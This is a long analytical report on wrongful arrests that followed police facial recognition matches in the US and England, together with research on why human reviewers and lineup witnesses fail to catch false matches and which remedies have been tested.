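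A deputy from Dillon's own county arrested him at home on 26 August, in front of his wife. Dillon said he had not left Fort Myers in two years, and the deputy replied that his county was not running the investigation. Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, after his lawyer gave them evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). He could presumably have supplied the same evidence in December 2023, when he spoke to the investigator by phone and offered to help.

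The agencies' responses mostly concern who was responsible for preventing the arrest. The Jacksonville Beach police said only that they submit warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to proceed. The sheriff of Jacksonville, T.K. Waters, whose sergeant had supplied the 93 percent figure, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas sheriff's office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to base probable cause solely on a search result. But the officer also had a lineup, so a rule against relying "solely" on the match would not clearly have stopped him.

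### Five more arrests

**Robert Williams.** Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop. In the search described earlier, an analyst picked Williams's old licence photograph from 486 candidates, although it was ninth on one program's list and the other program had not returned him. A detective then put the photograph in a lineup for a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor chose Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him and held him for about 30 hours. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, the warrant in his case, as in two other Detroit cases, was based solely on a false match and a lineup. His lawsuit led to a settlement that changed Detroit's rules.

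In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car in a supermarket car park and found out, when he tried to register it, that it was stolen. The sheriff's office ran a facial recognition search, which matched Jalil Richardson, who lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer then picked Richardson from a lineup. The widely repeated figure of an 85 percent match comes from his wife's account of what officers told her, in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

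Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about something else. He spent 86 days in jail, 33 in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Time cards showed he was at work when the thief sold the car. WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reports that his lawyer tried for months to present them. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

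The sheriff's office replied that it was "incorrect to assume" that facial recognition had been the deciding factor, and told WSOC-TV that the match was one of several tools behind the finding of probable cause. This may be true in that detectives waited for the buyer to choose from the lineup before they sought a warrant. But Reason could identify no investigative step besides the search and the lineup, and without the search there would have been no reason to show the buyer a photograph of a man from Charlotte.

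**Angela Lipps.** A woman used a fake US Army identity card to take tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search, which returned a social media photograph of Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Wendela explains in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that they had searched with the photograph on the fake card, not a confirmed picture of the thief. A fake card may carry somebody else's face, so even a correct match would not have shown who was at the bank counter. Lipps's lawyers say that she did not resemble the woman on the security footage and that no bank witness had identified her.

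A Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, obtained a nationwide warrant. In July 2025 federal marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after a neighbour's four children. She was in custody for nearly six months, until her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dismissed the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

SocialMag's *Une grand-mère détenue six mois suite à une erreur de reconnaissance faciale* attributes the first 108 days of her detention, in a Tennessee jail, to alleged probation violations in old, unrelated cases. She remained in detention after that because she could not pay bail of $100,000. But the marshals went after her because of the Fargo warrant.

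Lipps is suing Heck and the city for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* summarises their answer, in which they accept that the arrest may have been wrong but deny that they broke the law. They deny that Heck presented her as positively identified or failed to investigate further, and they stress that other agencies ran the searches. They also acknowledge that Fargo's police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training in its use. The detective who swore to the evidence therefore relied on another department's search without any rules from his own department for judging it.

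New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler. A facial recognition program can't detect such a difference because it compares only faces, and a custody photograph of the head and shoulders gives a reviewer little idea of height. Someone has to check the suspect's description against the records of the person matched, which takes little effort and doesn't require that person's cooperation.

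**Alvi Choudhury.** In January 2026 Thames Valley Police, in England, arrested Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. A retrospective search had matched him with the suspect on video. Police held him for almost ten hours. The force defended the arrest by saying that officers had compared the pictures themselves before deciding to arrest him. Their comparison may well have been careful, but it didn't corroborate the match because it relied on the same two faces.

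### The right face and the wrong man

In the Jacksonville case described earlier, a sex offender sent an undercover officer another man's photographs, and the software correctly matched them to the man pictured, a 38-year-old assistant manager at a supermarket. The sheriff's office charged him with soliciting a child online and with unlawful use of a communication device. Biometric Update reported that after he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them an infant. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, put the financial cost to him at $45,000.

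His case does not fit the ACLU's definition, which requires an incorrect search result, so even a complete count of false matches would miss arrests like his. Such arrests may become more common, because better software makes it easier to trace a stolen photograph to the innocent person it shows.

The consequences for the police were slight. Prosecutors keep a Brady list of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, found that the lead deputy was not on it. A spokesman for the State Attorney's Office said officers generally go on the list for things like dishonesty, "not for mistakes". That rule is defensible for a list about honesty, but it means a deputy can arrest the wrong man on a search result and nobody in her next case would learn of it from the list.

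### The steps the cases share

The known cases have a good deal in common. Dillon's lawyers call the pattern "materially identical" in all of them: police treat a search result as near-certain, use a lineup or some other visual confirmation, and then make an arrest without independent evidence. That overstates the similarity a little, since by Lipps's own account no witness at the banks picked her out.

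Many of these arrests began with a picture that was poor or that showed less than police assumed. In Dillon's case it was a photograph of a screen, and in Lipps's it came from a forged document. The quality of the picture isn't public for several of the other arrests, so it is hard to say how often a better one would have prevented the error. A better picture would not have prevented it in the copied-photograph case.

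Police then pursued one candidate and stopped looking for others. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, they arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 without waiting for the results of DNA and fingerprint tests, which would have pointed to someone else. He spent ten days in jail. In Kimberlee Williams's case, one of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected to the bank accounts, but nobody investigated the name. Detectives also overlooked obvious physical differences between the suspects and the people they arrested. In Detroit, Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspects in their cases.

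Police did ask for a second opinion on the face. Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whose arrests followed a misleading lineup. Richardson's case brings the total to at least eight, which is consistent with the complaint's figure of more than half of the 15. In other cases, including those of Parks and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer looked at the pictures and accepted the software's match.

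Few investigators checked where the candidate had been. Work records cleared Dillon and Richardson, and bank records cleared Lipps. Kimberlee Williams had social media posts tagged with locations in Oklahoma. Randal Quran Reid, whom Georgia police arrested in 2022 on a Louisiana warrant, had never been to Louisiana. In most of these cases, a detective could have requested this evidence by phone.

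When a matched person lives hundreds of miles from the crime, police have reason to doubt the match, though the distance is not conclusive, because thieves travel. If police ignore that doubt, the person tends to spend longer in jail, since they may have to wait for transfer to another state. Oliver and Robert Williams, who were arrested near home, were out within three days. Richardson waited more than a month for his transfer, and Lipps waited nearly four months. As galleries and search tools expand to cover the whole country, more candidates will live far from the crime.

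In some cases, police also gave the judge incomplete information. In Dillon's case they presented only a percentage, without the evidence against it, and in Kimberlee Williams's they did not mention the search at all. Lipps alleges that Heck did not tell the judge that her name was only a lead. Heck denies this. A judge who reads that a suspect "matched" and that a witness agreed cannot know that the witness's choice depended on the match, or that 485 other people were also candidates.

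The known wrongful arrests are a selective sample because they include only cases in which nobody checked the match properly. When a detective rings a candidate's employer, learns that he was at work and drops him, the case doesn't make the news. The known cases therefore show what goes wrong when police skip the check, but not how often that happens.

### Who was arrested

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, according to Yu and Wessler, and some are white, including Kimberlee Williams. Dillon is also white, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Richardson, who is Black, believes racial profiling played a part in his arrest. He says the witness described a man with dreadlocks and a big nose, then picked him from a lineup of men who looked nothing like him.

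Fifteen cases are too few to estimate the share precisely. If, for illustration, ten of the 15 people were Black, the share would be 67 percent, but a random sample of this size would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. Even 40 percent is far above the Black share of the US population, about one in seven, so chance alone would be a poor explanation.

The cause of this pattern is harder to establish. In tests, many algorithms have had higher false match rates for Black people, which would produce it. But so would a gallery of arrest photographs in which Black people are overrepresented, or more frequent searches for Black suspects, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. All of these could be true at once. The known cases also aren't a random sample, because they involve people who found out about the search and then found a lawyer or a reporter.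 To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know the race of everyone police searched for and everyone in the galleries, and which software each department used. For most of these arrests, that information is not public.

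## Why do human reviewers miss false matches?

Police usually defend facial recognition by saying that a person checks every match. Thames Valley Police said this after arresting Alvi Choudhury. Some laws now require such a check.

Human review catches false matches only if the reviewer can tell the right person from a look-alike and judges the faces without relying on the software's answer. Both are hard. People easily recognise friends and relatives, even in bad photographs, but are much worse at comparing strangers' faces. Searching millions of pictures makes the comparison harder still, because it returns the strangers who look most like the person in the probe image.

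### Telling look-alikes apart

Many tests of face matching use pairs of faces that people judged similar. Edakoth and colleagues studied how well people catch the mistakes that software actually makes. They ran four commercial algorithms on good-quality photographs of about 2,100 people, almost 9 million comparisons in all, and looked for pairs of different people that scored as a match. They sorted these false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair could pass, and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band for each algorithm. They excluded twins.

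Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of them false matches and three true. They had no time limit and rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the pictures showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

Volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches in the lowest band and 21 percent of those in the highest. They recognised only 67 percent of the true pairs, although every true pair had a higher similarity score than any false one. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but their figures show that it fell from about 91 to 79 percent, while the acceptance of false matches more than doubled.

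A stricter threshold leaves harder errors because it removes the easy ones. Two men who share little more than a beard and a round face may pass a loose threshold. Only people who look very much alike to the software pass a strict one, and most of them look alike to a person too. Reviewers therefore do worse as the software's settings improve, but this is not a reason to loosen the settings, as a rough calculation for one million comparisons between strangers makes clear:

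| False match rates at the edges of the band | False matches in the band | Share that reviewers accept | False matches left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | about 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10% | about 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 9 | 21% | about 2 |

The 10 percent follows from the study's published measures of how well volunteers told the pairs apart. With a threshold at one in 1,000, reviewers would face the false matches in all three rows and let through about 88. With a threshold at one in 100,000, they would face only those in the last row and let through about two. There would also be one false match above the top band, in a range the study did not test. The strict threshold is far safer overall, but reviewers can't be assumed to keep removing nine errors out of ten once the software has removed the obvious ones.

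The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but some made errors that were harder to catch. In the strictest band, volunteers accepted roughly 29 percent of the false matches from one algorithm and 17 percent of those from two others. This may be because some algorithms rely on much the same features as people do, so their mistakes also look right to a person, while another algorithm might confuse two people whose ears are clearly different. If so, a police force that buys software on accuracy alone could get errors that its staff are bad at spotting. But each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band, and some pairs were used for two algorithms, so the difference may come from a few unusually similar faces.

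Edakoth and colleagues are fairly hopeful about human review. Even untrained people caught about 80 percent of the hardest errors, and trained examiners would probably catch more. People can also use marks, scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore.

This helps, but less than "80 percent" suggests, because reviewers also reject true matches. In the earlier example of blurred probe images, the top candidate was the culprit in 200 of 1,000 searches. A reviewer who performed as the volunteers did on the hardest pairs would accept 134 of the 200 culprits and 168 of the 800 innocent people. The review would raise the share of candidates who were the culprit from 20 to 44 percent, but most of the people it approved would still be innocent.

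Police reviewers mostly work in worse conditions than the volunteers did. The photographs in the study were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. The volunteers compared one pair at a time, whereas a police search may return dozens of candidates. A reviewer with an independent 21 percent chance of accepting each of five look-alikes would accept at least one 69 percent of the time. The volunteers also saw no score and did not know that software had matched the faces. A gallery of 40 million people also contains closer look-alikes than a collection of 2,100. But the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band, so the average false match at those settings would be somewhat easier to catch.

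### When the picture is poor

Merino and colleagues, who reconstructed the search in the Robert Williams case, also measured how small a face can get before people can no longer judge it. They took pairs of custody photographs of men, chosen to be difficult, and shrank one photograph in each pair until the pupils were 30 to 5 pixels apart. They then enlarged it so that both faces were the same size. One hundred untrained students and university employees judged 320 pairs, half of which showed the same man, with 15 seconds for each pair.

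| Pixels between the pupils | Correct answers, people | Confidence, people | Correct answers, ArcFace software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 79% | 97% |
| 20 | 64% | 79% | 98% |
| 15 | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 51% | 77% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 71% | 27% |

At 10 pixels people were doing no better than a coin toss. They accepted 44 percent of the true pairs and up to 43 percent of the false ones, so their approval of a match carried almost no information. (The drop below 50 percent at 5 pixels is probably due to people who answered "unsure" or ran out of time, if the researchers counted those answers as wrong.)

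Confidence hardly changed. The figure in the table gives full weight to a plain "yes" or "no", half weight to "probably" and none to "unsure", so it shows that people kept giving firm answers after they could no longer see the difference. They also answered faster when the picture was worse. A supervisor would therefore learn little by asking a reviewer "are you sure?"

The software was far better than the people at every size except the smallest. This weakens the case for relying on a person as the safeguard, since the reviewer's judgment becomes unreliable while the algorithm still works well. But ArcFace was making one comparison at a time. A search of millions of faces would still return look-alikes that the reviewer could not tell from the culprit.

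The ten-pixel minimum comes from this test and is probably too low for police work. The test used clean custody photographs and changed only their resolution, whereas real footage usually has several faults at once. Even at 30 pixels, a third of the answers were wrong.

### Trained examiners and candidate lists

Some professionals do better than students. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff of the Australian Passport Office on the kind of list they saw at work. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most like the applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

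Passport officers who reviewed such lists every day got 48 percent right, the same as a group of students and other members of the public. Officers with longer service did no better, though some had been in the job for decades. Seven of the office's specialist examiners, who compared faces in detail when colleagues suspected fraud, got 69 percent right. They missed the applicant as often as everybody else but were much less likely to pick the wrong face, which is the error that matters most in a wrongful arrest.

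The experiment is old, it tested very few examiners, and examiners normally have far more than 18 seconds. The software has since improved a great deal, but that does not make the reviewer's task easier. White and colleagues noticed that people did worse on the experiment's lists than in earlier tests with ten faces, partly because the photographs were taken years apart and partly because the wrong faces came from a database of millions. A more accurate algorithm searching a larger gallery should find even closer look-alikes.

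Experts' accuracy also depends on image quality. In an experiment by Norell and colleagues, which Merino and colleagues summarise, 17 forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance pictures. Their accuracy was between 94 and 99 percent for the best pictures and between 45 and 54 percent for the worst.

### Leaning on the software

The other condition is that reviewers judge the match independently of the system. People tend to give a machine's answer too much weight, even when the evidence in front of them suggests it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

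Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how labels affect people's judgments of whether two faces match. Some of their 376 volunteers were told that a computer had judged each pair "same person" or "different people". Others were told that a human had made the judgment, and a third group saw no label. The labels were unrelated to whether the faces matched. Volunteers accepted 19 percent of the pairs showing different people as matches when there was no label, 25 percent when the label was "same" and 17 percent when it was "different".

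The labels changed how much resemblance people wanted before they would answer "same", but did not make them worse at seeing differences between faces. This matters for police work because every candidate reaches the reviewer with an implied label of "same", or at least "similar". It made no difference whether the label came from a computer or a person, although volunteers had more often said they distrusted other people's judgment. A detective who hears that a colleague "recognised" the suspect may therefore be swayed as much as one who sees a match on a screen.

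An increase from 19 to 25 percent is modest, and a careful reviewer would still reject most false matches. Algorithms influence reviewers more when the task is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that volunteers followed the algorithm more when the people pictured wore masks. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that people also followed it more when they were in a hurry, as an officer beside a live camera is. They also cite an early experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels despite instructions to ignore them.

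A similarity score could have the same effect as a label. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 people a surveillance picture of a robber and photos of three candidates, all presumably innocent men found online. They randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of resemblance to the robber was 4.2 for the man with the 98, 3.6 for the man with the 90 and 3.2 for the man with the 84.

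The scores changed what participants saw but not whom they accused, so the experiment supports only part of the worry about scores. About three-quarters of participants picked one of the three men as the robber, and their choices were spread almost evenly across the scores. It is more alarming that so many picked anyone, since they could have chosen "none of them", which was the right answer.

The order of search results can influence even experienced professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers shuffled the results of computerised fingerprint searches before passing them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top, and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

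### Other facts about the suspect

A reviewer may also know facts about a candidate, such as a criminal record, that are irrelevant to whether two pictures show the same face. If these facts influence the comparison, psychologists call this contextual bias.

In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with short biographies, again assigned at random. One candidate was described as recently paroled after committing similar crimes, another as a Coast Guard veteran, and the third as having been in prison when the robbery took place. Of the people who picked someone, 51 percent chose the man with the similar crimes, 23 percent the veteran and 26 percent the prisoner. The same face was about twice as likely to be chosen when its biography mentioned similar crimes as when it had either of the others.

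The biographies seem to have swayed participants more than the scores did, but the experiment cannot establish this because the biography task used only Black faces and the score task only white ones. Most of the participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. The participants were also not paying close attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors when recalling six simple facts about the candidates, and many may have overlooked that the prisoner had an alibi. Inattention would normally weaken an effect like this, so a professional who reads the file carefully might be swayed more.

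In New York, some specialists review the candidate match only after the detective has done a background check. If they see the results of that check, they no longer judge only the faces.

An earlier reviewer's opinion is another fact of this kind. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people short videos in the style of security footage, each followed by a photograph. Before some of the photographs, they told participants that a person with exceptional face recognition ability had already declared a match or ruled one out. These verdicts were often false.

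When the photograph showed the wrong man, participants who had heard no verdict correctly rejected him 79 percent of the time. That rate was 76 percent after a false "match" verdict, a drop too small to rule out chance, and 83 percent after a correct "no match". A false "no match" had a larger effect, reducing correct answers from 82 to 76 percent when the photograph showed the right man. Earlier verdicts clearly influenced people, but this experiment is weak evidence that a colleague's mistaken "match" makes the next reviewer approve it. The participants also had to remember the face from the video, whereas a police reviewer can look at both pictures side by side.

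### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Training face reviewers has had disappointing results. Curley and colleagues cite a review of 12 published studies in which training brought no overall improvement over control groups and lowered accuracy in half of the studies. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which teaching people to concentrate on particular facial features had better results. The Australian examiners were better than their colleagues, but nobody knows whether this came from training, feedback, working with other specialists or natural ability.

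Training in face comparison may not reduce bias either. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the one study to compare experts with novices directly found that misleading information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as it swayed undergraduates. Many police users have also had no training. A 2023 US government report, which Stewart and Kukucka cite, found that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it.

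Some police forces instead choose reviewers who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, known as "super-recognisers". London's Metropolitan Police set up a unit of them in 2014. Super-recognisers do better than average as a group, but the label is an unreliable guide to any one officer's ability. Curley and colleagues describe a study of 30 police officers who had already passed a screening as super-recognisers, in which only three were consistently more accurate across three hard tests.

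It is also unclear whether super-recognisers resist bias. In Curley's experiment, people who scored high on a standard face memory test were no less biased, but only one of the 195 participants scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser. It may be better to test staff on the job they will do. In the Australian study, individual passport officers scored from 20 to 85 percent, so choosing the best of them would have improved accuracy more than any known training course. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) describes a set of tests that includes the same eight-face lists.

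**Hiding similarity scores** from reviewers is easy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the system that Italian police use, which returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage for each. They divided 180 untrained people into groups that saw the percentages, did not see them, or saw them but were told to ignore them. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups.

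The percentages may have had an effect when people saw the candidates one at a time. If the culprit was not on the list, people picked an innocent person 24 percent of the time without percentages, 44 percent with them and 52 percent when told to ignore them. With only 20 people in each group, the pattern was not statistically significant. The experiment would be worth repeating with more people, because some forces now tell reviewers to disregard the number.

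The layout of the list had a clearer effect. When the list did not contain the culprit, people picked an innocent person 28 percent of the time if each screen showed a grid of several faces, and 41 percent of the time if the faces were in a column of four.

A reviewer could also decide first and see the machine's answer afterwards. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested several versions of this with software that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one version, 86 people judged each pair of faces alone and saw the software's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They gave in to a wrong answer in 0.9 percent of decisions, compared with 2.1 percent when they saw the answer from the start. But in another 1.9 percent of decisions, they made the same mistake as the software on their own and didn't look again because nothing contradicted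 them. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

That result shows a limit of any review by eye. Deciding before seeing the software's result keeps reviewers from dismissing a difference they would have noticed on their own, but it doesn't help when the software rates two faces as similar and they also look alike to the reviewer.

A second reviewer who does not know the first one's answer should help for similar reasons, and Stewart and Kukucka recommend it. None of these experiments tested it on facial recognition searches, but in related research, people working in pairs tend to compare faces more accurately than people working alone, and combining separate judgments is more accurate than relying on one. If two reviewers erred independently, each accepting 21 percent of the hardest false matches, both would accept only about 4 percent. The real figure would be higher because some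 false matches fool nearly everyone. Requiring both reviewers to agree would also reject more correct matches. At the 67 percent acceptance rate for true pairs, two independent reviewers would both accept fewer than half of them.

Shorter candidate lists give reviewers fewer chances to pick a look-alike. Stewart and Kukucka cite an earlier experiment in which longer lists made people less accurate. Robert Williams's photograph came ninth, so a list of eight would have left him out. But passport officers were still wrong half the time with eight faces. A short list will also sometimes leave out the culprit, particularly when the probe image is poor and he ranks below several strangers. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding a few faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as people who died before it, and counting how often reviewers choose them. Police could learn more about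 their own error rates this way, but the method remains untested for face searches.

The case for a minimum image quality is the most straightforward, because reviewers' accuracy falls steeply with resolution. Nobody has measured how many wrongful matches a minimum would prevent, and the right level is uncertain. Ten pixels between the pupils is clearly too few for a human reviewer. Merino and colleagues cite guidance from a US forensic standards body that suggests 64 to 128 pixels for the software, and more than 64 when conditions are not ideal. Many shop cameras would not meet that standard, and police would lose some correct leads along with the false ones. A minimum might also have excluded the picture that led to Robert Dillon's arrest.

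## Can a witness confirm a face match?

A second reviewer compares the same two photographs as the software, but a witness saw the culprit and, ideally, knows nothing about the search. Detectives therefore often follow a match with a photo lineup, which in the United States usually means one picture of the suspect and five of fillers. If the witness picks the suspect, police appear to have two separate pieces of evidence. Police had little more than a match and a lineup pick when they arrested Robert Dillon, Jalil Richardson and Porcha Woodruff, who were all innocent.

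### Why the witness's choice is not independent

A lineup needs fillers to test the police's suspicion. A witness with a vague memory may pick the face closest to that memory, and if the suspect is innocent, that face should usually be a filler's. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* (2026) calls picking a filler a relatively harmless error, because police know that the filler is innocent. Picking an innocent suspect is the dangerous error. In a lineup of six, a witness who guesses will pick him only one time in six if his face is no closer to the culprit's than the fillers' are.

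A lineup works well when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to his face. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the example of Brandon Mayfield, whom a mistaken fingerprint match linked to the Madrid train bombings. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud. Similar fingerprints don't imply similar faces, so a witness who had seen Daoud would have had no particular reason to pick Mayfield from a lineup, and this could have exposed the mistake.

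A facial recognition search looks for resemblance, so even when it returns the wrong man, he looks like the culprit. An officer then usually picks lineup fillers who look like that man. The ACLU objected to this in Dillon's lawsuit, in a passage that Reason quotes, because the fillers resemble the suspect and not the culprit. Of the six people in the lineup, the suspect is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory, whether or not he is guilty.

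Kovera (2023), in *Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera*, criticized the lineup that led to Robert Williams's arrest because the software had chosen him from millions of photographs, while the fillers came from a stock of pictures the police had saved. She thought it "highly probable" that he looked more like the thief than any filler did. The contractor who picked Williams had seen the thief only in the same security footage the software had used.

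Psychologists have long known that witnesses tend to pick a suspect who stands out. Colloff, Wade and Strange tested 8,925 people in *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* (2016), using suspects with distinctive features. When the lineup left the suspect standing out, people picked him more readily and were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Anyone who checks a lineup can see that only one of six faces has a scar, but a look-alike stands out only to someone who remembers the culprit, which makes the problem harder for police to notice.

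### The Notre Dame experiment

In July 2026, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues published the first experiment to test lineups built on face searches, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. Each student viewed six lineups, each with a different "culprit". All the faces came from police booking photographs of Black men.

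To learn a culprit's face, students studied one picture of him and then sorted eight more into two piles, four of him and four of other men. This took one to five minutes, and students could not continue until the piles were right. After a minute's break, they saw the six lineup pictures one at a time and answered yes or no to each. They could change their minds but could not go back to an earlier picture. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

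Each of the 622 lineups included either the culprit or an innocent look-alike, along with five fillers. To find the look-alikes, the researchers used ArcFace software to search for the culprit in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 pictures, and took the highest-ranked picture of someone else. The fillers were the same in every lineup for a given culprit.

| Person in the suspect's place | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence when picking anyone |
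|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% | 7.5 |
| Look-alike from 500 pictures | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Look-alike from 5,000 pictures | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% | 5.4 |
| Look-alike from 24,000 pictures | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

Students picked the look-alike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the look-alike from either smaller gallery, and both differences were statistically significant. They picked the look-alikes from the two smaller galleries about equally often. The results barely changed when the researchers left out lineups in which students had changed their minds.

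The lineup was reasonably fair when the look-alike came from the smallest gallery, since students picked the look-alike 8.2 percent of the time and the average filler 6.4 percent. With the largest gallery, they picked the look-alike 20.2 percent of the time and the average filler 8.5 percent. As the galleries grew, the look-alikes' average ArcFace similarity to the culprit rose from 0.18 to 0.25 and then 0.41, while their similarity to the fillers hardly changed. This supports the explanation that students picked the look-alikes because they resembled the culprit.

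The findings on confidence are weaker. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Students who picked someone were significantly more confident with the 24,000-picture gallery than with the 5,000-picture one, but not significantly more than with the 500-picture one. The confidence averages also include students who picked fillers, so they don't measure how confident students were when they picked the look-alike. In the largest-gallery lineups, students who picked fillers outnumbered those who picked the look-alike by about two to one.

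Witnesses were significantly more confident when the culprit was present than in any of the other lineups, so their confidence has some value as evidence. But witnesses can be certain and still be wrong, as the restaurant manager who picked Dillon was.

### How far the results apply to real cases

The students studied clear photographs calmly and took the test a minute later, whereas a real witness may have seen the face for a few frightened seconds and then waited weeks. The experiment used only Black men's faces and did not record the students' race, even though people find faces of another race harder to tell apart.

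The small number of faces is a more serious limit. Only six of the eight culprits had a look-alike from the largest gallery, so one or two unusually close resemblances could account for much of the increase. The usual significance tests understate this uncertainty because they treat each lineup as a separate observation. The largest gallery also came from a newer release of the photograph collection, so the galleries differed in more than size.

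Other features of the experiment probably made the problem look smaller than it is. The researchers chose fillers who resembled the culprit, which gave the look-alike more competition than the usual police method would. Their galleries were also much smaller than the ones police search. If only one in 20 of the 49 million pictures in the Williams search showed people of his race and sex, that would still be about 2.5 million, a hundred times the largest gallery in the experiment.

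Police usually have an examiner choose from the candidate list, but the experiment did not include this step. An examiner would reject some look-alikes, but any who looked right to the examiner would be likely to look right to the witness too.

### What a witness's choice adds

Argueta and colleagues do not calculate how much a witness's choice should raise suspicion, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Students picked the culprit in 54.9 percent of the lineups that included him. They picked the look-alike in 8.2 percent of lineups when he came from the smallest gallery and 20.2 percent when he came from the largest. Students were therefore about 6.7 times as likely to pick the suspect if he was guilty as if he was a look-alike from the smallest gallery (54.9 ÷ 8.2), but only about 2.7 times as likely for the largest gallery (54.9 ÷ 20.2).

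Imagine 1,000 suspects, each with a 10 percent chance of being the culprit once police have taken the face match into account. Witnesses would pick about 55 of the 100 guilty ones. If the 900 innocent suspects were like the look-alikes from the smallest gallery, witnesses would pick about 74 of them, so a suspect they picked would be guilty 43 percent of the time. If the innocent suspects were like the look-alikes from the largest gallery, witnesses would pick about 182 of them, and the figure would be 23 percent. The same calculation works for other starting points:

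| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a witness picks the suspect (500 pictures) | After a witness picks the suspect (24,000 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 5% |
| 10% | 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 87% | 73% |

These percentages are approximate. Sampling error alone could put the ratio of 2.7 anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.1, and one group of students saw the culprits while another saw the look-alikes from the largest gallery. Still, in both columns, a suspect whose initial probability of guilt is 10 percent remains more likely to be innocent than guilty.

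Fillers who look more like the culprit would help somewhat. In the largest-gallery lineups, 62.5 percent of students picked someone. If just as many had picked someone from six faces equally close to the culprit's, a sixth of them, or about 10 percent of all students, would have picked the look-alike, instead of 20 percent. But fillers who look very much like the culprit also draw witnesses away from him when he is present. They are also hard to find. The obvious source is the rest of the candidate list, but police can't use those people until they know that none of them is the culprit.

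### When two witnesses agree

In Richardson's case, the police pointed out that they had two witnesses. The man who bought the stolen car and his brother picked Richardson separately, after spending about 30 minutes with the seller, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). Both were wrong, even though they had a far better look at the seller than most witnesses get of a suspect.

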